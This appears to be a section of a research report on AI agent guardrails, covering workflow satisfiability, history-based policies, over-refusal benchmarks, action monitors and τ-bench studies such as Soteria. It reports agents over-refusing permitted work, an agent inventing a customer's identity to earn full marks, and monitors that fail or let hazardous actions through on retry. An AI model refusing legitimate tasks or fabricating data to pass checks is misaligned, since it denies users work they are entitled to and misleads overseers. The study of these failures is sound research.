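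Access-control researchers have studied this problem since the 1990s. *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems* (Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri, 1999) expresses such constraints as logic programs and gives algorithms for checking that the constraints are consistent and for assigning people to steps without violating them. *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Authorization Systems* (Wang and Li, 2010) analyses how hard it is to decide whether a given group of people can complete a workflow.

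The input to this workflow satisfiability problem is a set of steps, a set of users, a list of who may perform each step, and constraints between steps, such as requiring different people. A plan assigns an authorised user to every step. The workflow is satisfiable if at least one plan meets all the constraints. With Ana and Ben, there are 2³ = 8 possible plans for the three steps, and all of them give at least two steps to the same person.

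If the company hires Carla, who may only prepare payments, the workflow can be completed, because Carla can prepare a payment, Ana can approve it and Ben can pay it. But Ana may still prepare a payment herself. Ben then has to approve it, and nobody is left to pay it. This is the same kind of trap as the staging deployment in the previous section. To prevent it, the software would have to check before each step that authorised people would still be available for the later steps, and refuse Ana's request to prepare the payment even though no written rule forbids it.

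With three people for three steps, a single absence also blocks payments. Wang and Li studied this too, and distinguished between people who are absent from the start and people who become unavailable partway through.

Workflow satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether every step can be assigned to a permitted user without breaking a rule, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Map colouring shows why it is hard. Suppose each step is a country, each user is a colour, any user may perform any step, and neighbouring countries need different users. A valid assignment is then a colouring in which no two neighbours match, and deciding whether three colours are enough for a map is NP-complete.

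Several common cases are easier.

- If there are no constraints between steps, each step just needs at least one authorised person.
- If every step needs a different person, a plan exists exactly when every group of steps has at least as many authorised people as steps. Standard matching algorithms find such a plan quickly. Ana and Ben fail this test because there are three steps and two people.
- If the constraints only require "the same person" or "different people", the problem is manageable when there are few steps, however many employees the company has.

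In the last case, any steps that the same person must perform can first be merged, leaving k steps. A step with at least k authorised people can be assigned last, because the other steps use at most k − 1 of them. Each remaining step has at most k − 1 candidates, so there are at most (k − 1)ᵏ combinations to check. For ten steps that is about 3.5 billion, regardless of how many employees the company has. Most approval chains are much shorter, so computing time is a poor reason to skip the check.

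*Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Cohen, Crampton and colleagues, 2014) extended this kind of result to any constraint that doesn't depend on which particular people are involved, such as "at least three people must take part". Constraints based on relationships, such as "the approver must be the preparer's manager", are harder. Wang and Li showed that a similar shortcut probably doesn't exist for arbitrary relationships, but general-purpose logic solvers handled reasonably sized instances efficiently in their experiments.

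### Approvals that depend on a session's history

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* includes a rule that lets an agent sell shares only if, within the previous hour, somebody approved a sale of the same stock in the same quantity.

With a rule like this, a company can require an approval that nobody is allowed to give. The approval is itself a tool call, so unless a policy permits it, the engine denies it and records an error. The rule for sales counts only approvals recorded as successful responses, so it never matches and the agent can never sell. AWS's documentation warns policy authors about this and tells them to make sure a policy allows the earlier action.

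HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a republished AWS post, explains that AgentCore keeps a separate history for each user, even if two users give the same session ID. If Ana's agent needs Ben to approve a sale and he does so under his own login, the approval therefore goes into his history and doesn't count for her agent. The agent would need another way to get his approval, such as a tool that sends Ben the request and returns his answer to Ana's session.

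Approvals can also lapse. A rule can look back at most 24 hours, so an approval given on Friday evening no longer counts on Monday. If an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy while the agent is working, the service ends the session, and the agent has to start again with an empty history.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's automated reasoning tools don't support temporal conditions. AWS plans to add liveness properties and policies for handoffs between agents. Microsoft says its toolkit for governing agents also works on individual tool calls and does not yet correlate sequences of them.

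Without such tools, authors can easily misjudge how their rules combine. The republished AWS post, for example, describes a private bank's agent that needs an adviser's approval for trades over $25,000 and a market price no more than 30 seconds old. These requirements appear as two separate permits, but one matching permit is enough to allow a trade. If the bank installed the policies as printed, a $30,000 trade with a fresh price would go through without approval. Another policy should stop trades after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser, but as printed it permits trades only after such a gap, so used alone it would block the agent whenever the adviser had been in contact more recently.

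The bank could write the approval and price requirements as forbid policies with exceptions, so that both apply to every large trade. But forbid policies are also the ones that can combine to block a trade.

### Which requirements fit into such rules

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how many real requirements symbolic guardrails can enforce. These are checks in ordinary program code that don't rely on a model's judgement. Of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks they reviewed, 85% stated no requirements precise enough to verify.

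They then analysed 126 requirements for three agents: an airline's customer service agent, a car's voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Language models had written the requirements for the medical assistant, because its benchmark had none. Symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 of the 126, or 74%. For 88 of those, simple checks were enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other five needed rules about sequences of actions or where information flows.

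The requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups. Some concerned the agent's tone, and some prohibited made-up information. Others set a procedure for the conversation, such as collecting the customer's details before the trip details. The rest needed common sense, such as recognising whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation.

Hong and colleagues suggest that developers can replace some of these with rules that code can check. For example, the software could block compensation until the customer's response exactly matches the word "compensation". This more precise rule would be easy to enforce, but it would also block legitimate requests, such as a customer asking for "something to make up for the delay".

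The study also compared agents with and without the guardrails. Both versions had the full policy in their prompts. The success rates are for first attempts.

| Tasks and model | Runs breaking an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
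| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The guardrails reduced violations of these rules to zero because they reject any call that breaks one. Success rates rose in all four comparisons, although the airline differences were not statistically significant. A version of the medical agent with more general tools and no guardrails succeeded on 64% of tasks, which was not significantly different from the 67% with guardrails.

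This is good evidence that enforcing rules doesn't have to make agents less useful. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped by explaining which requirement a call had broken, so the agent could try a safer alternative. That works only if the rules permit an alternative. Each benchmark's rules formed a single policy written for that agent's job, so the experiment didn't test what happens when several teams add rules independently.

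## Harmless actions stopped by mistake: how errors add up over a long task

Guardrails that rely on a model's judgement can also stop harmless actions by mistake, which is called over-refusal. In a chat, the user loses one answer and can rephrase the question. An agent may need dozens of actions to finish one task, so even if a guardrail rarely stops any single action by mistake, the chance that it stops at least one of them can be high.

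### From refused questions to refused actions

Researchers first measured over-refusal in chat models, which tend to react to alarming words. A model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Röttger and colleagues published XSTest in 2024 to test for such mistakes with safe prompts that sound dangerous, and Cui and colleagues followed with the larger OR-Bench in 2025. OR-Bench sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer other suggestions without answering. The over-refusal rate is the share of safe prompts that get either kind of refusal. Both tests are still used for chat models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, averages the rates on 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench.

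Whether an agent's action is harmless often depends on more than the wording of the request. Deleting old backups may be fine or disastrous, depending on whose they are and whether anyone approved it, and the agent may find this out only partway through the task. Newer benchmarks therefore give agents tools and compare their refusals with the permissions that applied. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) separates over-refusal from justified refusal, where a policy or an approval requirement gave the agent good reason to decline. It uses a language model as judge only when the policies and permissions don't directly determine the answer.

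Definitions of over-refusal still differ. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts any refusal of a benign task, however harmful the text involved, so a model that won't translate a threatening letter for its recipient has over-refused. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. An agent over-refuses if it fails an authorised task after refusing, stopping or avoiding a necessary step when it had at least one next action that broke no rule and still left a way to complete the task. There must also be evidence in the record that the agent misjudged safety or permission, since it might have lacked the skill. If no such action existed, the rules themselves block the task, as with the report that nobody could send, and stopping is not over-refusal.

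### What a one percent error rate does to a long task

Suppose a task needs 30 harmless actions and five checks examine each one. Each check wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others. The agent needs 150 correct verdicts, and the chance of getting them all is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. With k checks, n actions and an error rate of p, the chance is (1 − p)ᵏⁿ. For 95% of these tasks to run without a wrong stop, each check could err on only about one harmless action in 2,900.

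Retries can prevent most of these failures. If a check that stops an action runs once more, and the second result is independent of the first, the action is blocked only if both results are wrong. The chance of that is 0.01², or 0.0001, so about 98.5% of tasks (0.9999¹⁵⁰) finish. If the agent has to resubmit the action to all five checks, about 93% finish, because a different check may err the second time.

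Retrying also makes harmful actions more likely to get through. A check that stops 90% of attempts at a harmful action stops two independent attempts in a row only 81% of the time.

It is also optimistic to assume that a second verdict is independent of the first, since many classifiers always return the same verdict for the same input. In the table, every check wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions on average, and the check that stopped an action is rerun on it once.

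| How each check treats harmless actions | Tasks with no wrong stop | Tasks that finish with retries |
|---|---|---|
| Stops any action 1% of the time, at random | 22% | 98.5% |
| Stops 2% of actions half the time and never stops the rest | 22% | 47% |
| Always stops the same 1% of actions | 22% | 22% |

So a developer who knows only the average error rate can't tell whether retrying will help.

Errors may also be correlated between checks, since classifiers trained on similar examples are likely to make similar mistakes. Five checks that always agree act as one, so if each wrongly stops 1% of actions, 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of 30-action tasks finish without a mistaken block. Errors may be correlated within a task too. If every action in 1% of tasks looks suspicious and nothing else does, 99% of tasks run smoothly, but people whose work falls in the remaining 1% can never use the agent for it. Correlation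 therefore tends to reduce the number of tasks affected but make each block harder to get past.

If a check errs at random and retries are unlimited, an agent can always get a harmless action past it eventually. The rules are then formally nonblocking, even if the check errs 99% of the time. But a check that always stops a certain action has the same effect as a rule forbidding it. If every route to the goal includes such an action, the agent can't finish the task, and it can't tell whether the rules themselves or a mistaken check caused the block. Someone who can read the written policy can tell, because the policy allows the action.

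The agent might also get past a mistaken block by changing the input, for example by describing the same action more clearly. But an attacker would also reword a harmful action to get it past the check.

### Refusals cluster in the work that needs help most

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. That figure includes vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as well as flat refusals.

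Refusal rates varied widely around the average. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. If refusals were independent, an agent that needed help with one malware analysis and one hardening step would get both only 37% of the time, compared with 77% at the average refusal rate.

Refusals also clustered by meaning. Campbell and colleagues used numerical representations of the text to find the ten requests most similar to each request. The models had refused 32.7% of the requests similar to a refused one, against 12.3% of those similar to one they hadn't refused. This suggests that after a refusal, another request for the same kind of help is more likely than average to be refused, although the comparison doesn't measure what happens when somebody repeats a request word for word.

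The models refused requests more often when they mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team (21.8%, compared with 11.6% of the rest). The two groups might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also rewrote the authorised requests without those statements, and refusals fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to bypass their safeguards. This matters for agents because their system prompts often state what they may do.

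Campbell and colleagues write that agents, unlike people, cannot rephrase a refused request. Whether an agent can do so depends on the software around the model, since some systems return a blocked action to the agent for revision. The researchers' data all came from single exchanges between a person and a model, so they didn't test agents directly.

### Matched tasks with and without permission

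When an agent fails a sensitive task, it may have been too cautious or not capable enough. To tell which, Yang and colleagues built groups of four tasks that use the same tools and similar workflows.

- An openly harmful task serves as the starting point.
- A disguised version looks routine but still requires a forbidden action.
- A plainly harmless version uses the same tools for lawful work.
- A risky-looking version sounds suspicious, but the agent has permission for everything it needs to do.

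They ran 17 systems on 1,000 such groups, with a language model simulating the tools' responses. The table gives some of the results.

| System | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
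| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The two Qwen models are the best evidence that caution, more than lack of skill, causes the failures. The uncensored version completed more than twice as many authorised tasks as the other, so a model of that size can do most of them. It also carried out far more forbidden actions. But the trade-off between caution and usefulness varies between models. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5 on the forbidden tasks and completed twice as many of the authorised ones.

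The software that runs the model also affects how many legitimate tasks it completes. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the risky-looking authorised tasks in the coding tool Codex and 36.6% in OpenClaw, which pushes the model to keep using its tools until the task is done. Safety on the forbidden tasks was about 99% in both.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small module that revises the agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has learned so far in the task. Across ten systems, it raised completion of the authorised tasks by 18.2 percentage points on average and safety on the forbidden ones by 5.4 points, so some of the caution is avoidable.

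The researchers designed the authorised tasks to look suspicious, so these percentages don't describe ordinary work. The scoring is also rough. Human and automatic helpfulness scores were within one point of each other in 91% of comparisons, but the scale runs only from 0 to 3 and the pass mark is 2, so a one-point difference can turn a pass into a failure.

### Earlier refusals make later ones more likely

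The calculation with 150 verdicts assumed a constant error rate throughout a task. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) found in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* that the rate can rise with the number of refusals already in the conversation. They filled the history with up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then gave the model ordinary tasks such as checking a bank balance.

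| Model | Ordinary tasks refused, no examples | After 5 examples | After 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

An agent with a refusal rate of 0.6% gets through ten independent tasks without a refusal 94% of the time, compared with 25% at a refusal rate of 12.8%. But the refusal rate barely changed for two of the models in the table, so this doesn't hold for every model.

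The researchers wrote the refusals in these histories, and those refusals were correct. An agent's own mistaken refusals, or error messages from an outside monitor, could plausibly have the same effect, but the experiment didn't test either.

The main experiment shows that an agent can become safer without becoming less useful. After completing 20 ordinary tasks, all seven models responded more safely to a harmful request, by 9 to 52 percentage points, and on average used their tools as well as before. Training one model, Qwen3-4B, on examples that included refusals also made it much safer, but its score on a test of multi-step tool use fell from 64% to 17%, largely because it stopped calling tools.

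### Monitors that check each action

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested an outside monitor on an agent that operates a desktop computer. They added hazards to tasks that the agent could already complete, producing 45 tasks that can all still be done safely. In one, the user asks the agent to clear YouTube entries from a browser history that also contains added entries it should leave alone.

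The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the monitor was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most accurate of the four models tested as monitors. When the monitor blocked an action, it explained why, and the agent could propose up to two alternatives. If the monitor rejected those too, the run ended.

| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed unsafely | 37.8% | 33.3% |
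| Ended after repeated blocks | – | 4.4% |

The success rates were identical with and without the monitor because two changes cancelled out. One task went from an unsafe run to a safe success, and another that had succeeded without the monitor was blocked. The monitor also halted one unsafe run. With 45 tasks, each percentage difference reflects only one or two runs. The agent may also have acted differently the second time, so blocking the previously successful task wasn't necessarily a mistake.

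In a separate test of single actions, the monitor correctly allowed all 49 actions taken from ordinary tasks. Judging from its published scores, it wrongly blocked about three of the 31 acceptable actions taken from tasks with added hazards. The samples are small, but wrong stops seem to be concentrated in the tasks with hazards.

Some monitors try to predict what an action will lead to before allowing it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this with four models on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. On the digital tasks, a monitor that could block actions raised the safety score for all four models. Completion scores fell for three of them, at worst from 85.7 to 77.3 out of 100, and the average task required processing about six times as much text.

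Zhao and colleagues then reversed the monitor's predictions, so that it blocked actions it had judged safe and allowed those it had judged risky. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, while the completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, safety reached 100 and completion fell to 4.7. Anyone comparing safety scores alone would therefore have picked the reversed monitor over the working one for both models, just as they would rate an idle agent as safe because it breaks no prohibitions.

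One of their household cases shows how a monitor's advice can fail. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The monitor blocked the pour and told the agent to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the strip couldn't be switched off in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, the monitor estimated the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, and allowed the action although the strip was still on. The run failed both the safety check and the task.

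If the monitor had kept its first verdict, the agent could not have followed the monitor's advice and might not have been able to finish the task. Instead, the monitor changed its verdict on the retry and let a hazardous action through. A monitor that recommends a safer step needs information about whether the agent can take it.

### Why developers accept false alarms

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that block potentially dangerous requests in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. On June 30, it announced another classifier to stop a newly discovered way around the safeguards. The new classifier also flags harmless requests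 more often during routine coding and debugging.

These classifiers stop some legitimate users by mistake and others by design. In its description of the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says it intends to allow debugging, log analysis and taking malware apart to study it, so a block on any of these is probably a false alarm. It intends to block penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to attack its own systems, until it has better ways to confirm who is asking. A more accurate classifier would therefore help programmers who are blocked while debugging, but it would still block penetration testers.

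Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, mainly for health and educational questions. The classifiers still blocked requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unsuitable for professional research and drug development. In the system card for the later Fable 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. It kept a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cybersecurity abilities, so the safeguards still trigger more readily than those of the less capable Opus 5.

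Overall rates are a poor guide to any particular user's experience. Tech Jack Solutions reports an early Anthropic figure that Fable 5's classifiers intervened, correctly or not, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards interfered.

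A blocked request to Fable 5 usually goes to a less capable Claude model, so an agent may still be able to continue. In a test of agents described in the same article, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the effect of switching models. But it suggests that a fallback is much less damaging than a block with no fallback.

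Anthropic accepts false alarms mainly because a false alarm frustrates a user, whereas a missed harmful request could help somebody build a biological weapon. Harmless and harmful requests can also be hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against. If the classifier also blocks harmless requests that are close to harmful ones, someone who tricks it slightly is likely to reach only harmless material. A broad classifier also let Anthropic release the model while it worked on a better classifier, and it says the release would otherwise have taken weeks or months longer. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users who dislike being sent to the weaker model 5% of the time should compare that with having only the weaker model.

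These arguments compare one false alarm with one missed danger. For an agent, the harm from false alarms grows with the length of the task, so a margin of caution that is tolerable in a chat may be too wide for a job with hundreds of steps. Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can use models without safeguards, so the safeguards mostly burden defenders. This objection is strongest where those models are good enough for an attack, and weaker where the guarded model can do something that no freely available model can. Anthropic gives that difference in capability as its reason for blocking the search for the most complex software vulnerabilities.

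## Airline and retail service agents: blocked calls and finished tasks

Researchers can use customer service tasks to measure, in the same run, how well a guardrail prevents rule violations and how often it keeps an agent from finishing legitimate tasks, because each task comes with written rules and a result that a program can check. The studies in this section all use τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024, or its 2025 successor, τ²-bench.

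In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline (50 tasks) or an online shop (115 tasks). A second language model plays the customer and reveals the customer's request a little at a time. The agent has the company's written policy and a set of tools for looking up and changing bookings or orders. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in.

Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a full refund on a cheap ticket they bought days ago. In these cases the correct final database is unchanged, so the agent can complete the task by refusing or by passing the customer to a human.

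*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) points out that the airline and retail tools in τ²-bench differ in how they enforce policy. The airline tools carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the policy forbids, so compliance depends on the agent. Many of the retail tools check the policy's conditions themselves and return an error if a request violates them.

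### Safe success

The final database doesn't show which steps the agent took. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4-mini cancelled two airline reservations without first checking whether the customer had already flown part of either trip. The benchmark gave it full credit because the task called for the cancellations.

Safe success rate leaves such runs out. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, define it as

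safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly with no rule broken) ÷ (all tasks).

Subtracting it from the ordinary success rate gives the unsafe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completed by breaking a rule.

Counting blocked actions doesn't measure whether an agent completes its tasks. A monitor can intercept every forbidden call while the agent gives up each time and completes nothing. If a better agent never attempts a forbidden call, the monitor has nothing to intercept, so the interception rate can't reflect the improvement.

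### Why stopping 94% of forbidden actions didn't help

In one study, a verifier stopped up to 94% of an agent's forbidden actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues, who consider this the most consequential result in their survey, call the gap the verifier tax and attribute it to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes. The original study supports the numbers but little of the explanation.

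*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench, comparing three designs over 2,970 runs. In the simplest, the model calls tools directly. In Triad, the same model plans a step, proposes an action and then, as verifier, approves or rejects it. Triad-Safety also gives the verifier policy rules. After a rejection, the agent sees the reason and can revise, but if the verifier rejects three proposals in a row, the software carries out the last one anyway.

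The 94% figure (94.1%, to be exact) is for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. The table shows how often each design succeeded.

| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, Triad | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
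| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Safe success was no higher without a verifier in any of the four rows, so the verifier can't have caused the low rates. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless list the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate). Sah and colleagues use "tax" mainly for the extra computation. The designs with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

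Most of the violations were invented identifiers, which appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give personal details. The agent searched for a customer named John Doe with the ZIP code 12345, the search succeeded, and the run earned full marks. That agent had no verifier, so it wasn't inventing details to get around a blocked call.

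The verifier's instructions may explain why it made so little difference. It had to reject changes to the database until the agent had confirmed the customer's identity, but approve every search for a customer. Without that exception, it would block every task at the first step, because the agent needs the search to establish who the customer is. But the exception also lets through searches for invented names, which the study's scoring counts as violations. The 94.1% figure presumably excludes these searches.

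Sah and colleagues propose a stricter gate that would reject any identifier the agent hadn't retrieved with an earlier tool call. Taken literally, this rule would bring the block back, because the details for the first search can only come from the customer. A workable version would also have to accept what the customer typed.

They also argue that agents rarely recover from a rejection, but in their data, rejections alone seem to have done limited damage. Runs with no rejections or tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with only rejections and 7.7% for runs with both. These figures include unsafe successes. Agents also seldom got stuck in repeated rejections. Of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, only 28 had three rejections in a row, and one of those 28 succeeded.

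Dantas and colleagues have little confidence in the numbers. They rated the evidence for the finding Very Low, the lowest of four grades in GRADE, a system from medicine for judging how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one. The finding comes from one study of one kind of task, and they found no confidence interval for the 94% and 5% figures. Seven of the survey's nine main claims got the same grade.

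### Blocks that help the agent finish

Like Hong and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues found that blocking tool calls can raise an agent's success rate. They wrote four short programs, called gates, that compare a proposed change with the database before the tool runs. One checks whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation. The gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on the 50 airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a second experiment with three times as many runs.

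The permissive airline tools explain this. Without gates, 78% of the failures were wrong database states that had produced no error message, so the agent had no sign that anything was wrong. A gate keeps the database intact and returns an error describing what was wrong with the call. When a customer asks for something forbidden, blocking the call may be most of what the task requires.

The four gates had very uneven effects. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls in the audit, all for changes that the reference solutions avoid. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, but the reference solution makes 40 of those changes. Retrying can't get past a mistaken block because the gate always returns the same result. In another task, the agent kept hitting a gate, never found a permitted plan, and failed all five attempts.

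On eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce much of the policy, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be chance, but the researchers traced most of it to a bug that made a gate block corrected calls the tool itself would have accepted. A redundant guardrail can block a task if its version of the rule is slightly wrong.

### Soteria checks a plan before the agent acts

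A gate checks one call at a time and gives the agent no guidance on what to do next. Soteria, by He and colleagues at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, has the agent write a complete plan, checks the plan against the rules, and keeps it available in case a monitor blocks a call.

The rules come first. A language model translates the company's policy and tool descriptions into logical formulas, and people check and correct them, which took a few hours per benchmark. Some formulas are contracts for a single tool, stating what must be true of its inputs and what it guarantees about its result. Others constrain the whole sequence of calls. The rule that an agent must check for flown flights before cancelling becomes

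∀c ∈ Cancel ∃d ∈ NoFlown: d ≺ c ∧ d.reservation = c.reservation ∧ d.result = true.

In words, every cancellation must follow a check on the same reservation that confirmed no flight had been flown.

The plan is a guarded transition system, which is a flowchart with conditions on its arrows. Each state is a stage of the procedure, and each arrow between states may include a tool call. An arrow's guard is a condition on what the agent has learned so far, such as "the customer booked within the last 24 hours". A plan ends either in an accepting state, where the task is done, or in a halting state, where the agent can't safely continue. The planner can combine ready-made sub-plans for common procedures such as cancelling or refunding.

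Dafny, a program that proves properties of other programs, then checks three things:

- Every tool call satisfies the tool's contract.
- Every path through the plan obeys the policy formulas.
- The plan can always make progress.

For the progress check, let Σ(s) describe everything that could be true when the plan reaches state s, and let g₁ to gₙ be the guards on the arrows leading out of s. For each state that isn't an end state, Σ(s) must be satisfiable, meaning that some run could reach s. Σ(s) must also imply g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, so that the plan can follow at least one arrow whatever the agent has learned.

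Soteria doesn't allow loops in plans, so a plan that passes must end along every path, as long as the tools behave as their contracts specify. This is stronger than nonblocking, which requires only that an end remain reachable. But halting counts as an end, so the check doesn't show that the task can be completed. If a company's rules conflicted, as in the example of the report that needs both approval and redaction, every plan that sent the report would fail, while a plan that halted without sending it could pass. The result wouldn't show that the rules were the cause.

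When a plan fails, the planner gets a description of the fault and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. If no attempt passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't verify.

### Cancelling a reservation

Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123, and the policy has two conditions: none of the flights may have been flown, and the customer must have booked within the last 24 hours. (The benchmark's real policy has further exceptions, for business class and insurance among others.)

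The planner's first attempt looks up the reservation and calculates the hours since booking. It cancels the reservation if that number is 24 or less, and halts if it is more than 24. This passes the progress check because the two branches cover every case. If the second branch had said "more than 30", a booking made 26 hours ago would have matched neither branch, and the check would have failed.

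However, the plan fails the policy check because no path verifies whether any flights have been flown. Dafny reports which formula failed, and the planner adds the missing step after the lookup. This all happens before the agent does anything to the booking.

The model that carries out the plan may still depart from it, so a monitor tests each call before it runs. The monitor evaluates the formulas on the record of calls so far plus the proposed call. If the model tries to cancel straight after the lookup, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message that the agent must check for flown flights first. The model also receives the rest of the plan, without the branches that results have ruled out. It then runs the check, finds no flown flights, and cancels on the second try.

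By default, Soteria lets the model leave the plan whenever the rules allow it. Its strict mode permits only the calls in the plan. He and colleagues describe a customer who wants to cancel one reservation and look up another. In strict mode, Soteria blocks the lookup at the cancellation stage because the plan doesn't include it there, even though the lookup is harmless and the customer asked for it. The default mode allows the lookup.

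One of the airline formulas restricts even transfers to a human, requiring an agent that has opened a customer's profile to look up at least one reservation first. If the customer has never booked, the agent could satisfy the formula as written only by making a pointless lookup.

### Results on 207 tasks

He et al. tested Soteria with four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs such as editing files and documents. They compared it with an agent with no guardrail and with three guardrail systems. NeMo Guardrails uses a model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check the agent's actions against written rules as it works. The table shows safe success rates for Soteria and for the best of the four alternatives in each case.

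| Model | Airline, best alternative | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best alternative | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, best alternative | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

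Soteria had the highest rate in all twelve comparisons, and its agents broke none of the formulas. The researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks to see which ones mattered.

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini, completed | GPT-5.4-mini, completed safely | Gemini 3 Flash, completed | Gemini 3 Flash, completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 54% | 44% | 58% | 32% |
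| + verification | 56% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| + sub-plans | 54% | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| + monitor | 60% | 60% | 62% | 62% |

Verifying the plans added little by itself, while the monitor added 10 points of safe success for one model and 24 for the other. With Gemini, overall completion stayed at 62%, but all of those completions were now safe. Dantas and colleagues describe the opposite pattern. A likely reason for the difference is that many violations here were skipped lookups and checks, which an agent can easily go back and do once it gets a message listing them.

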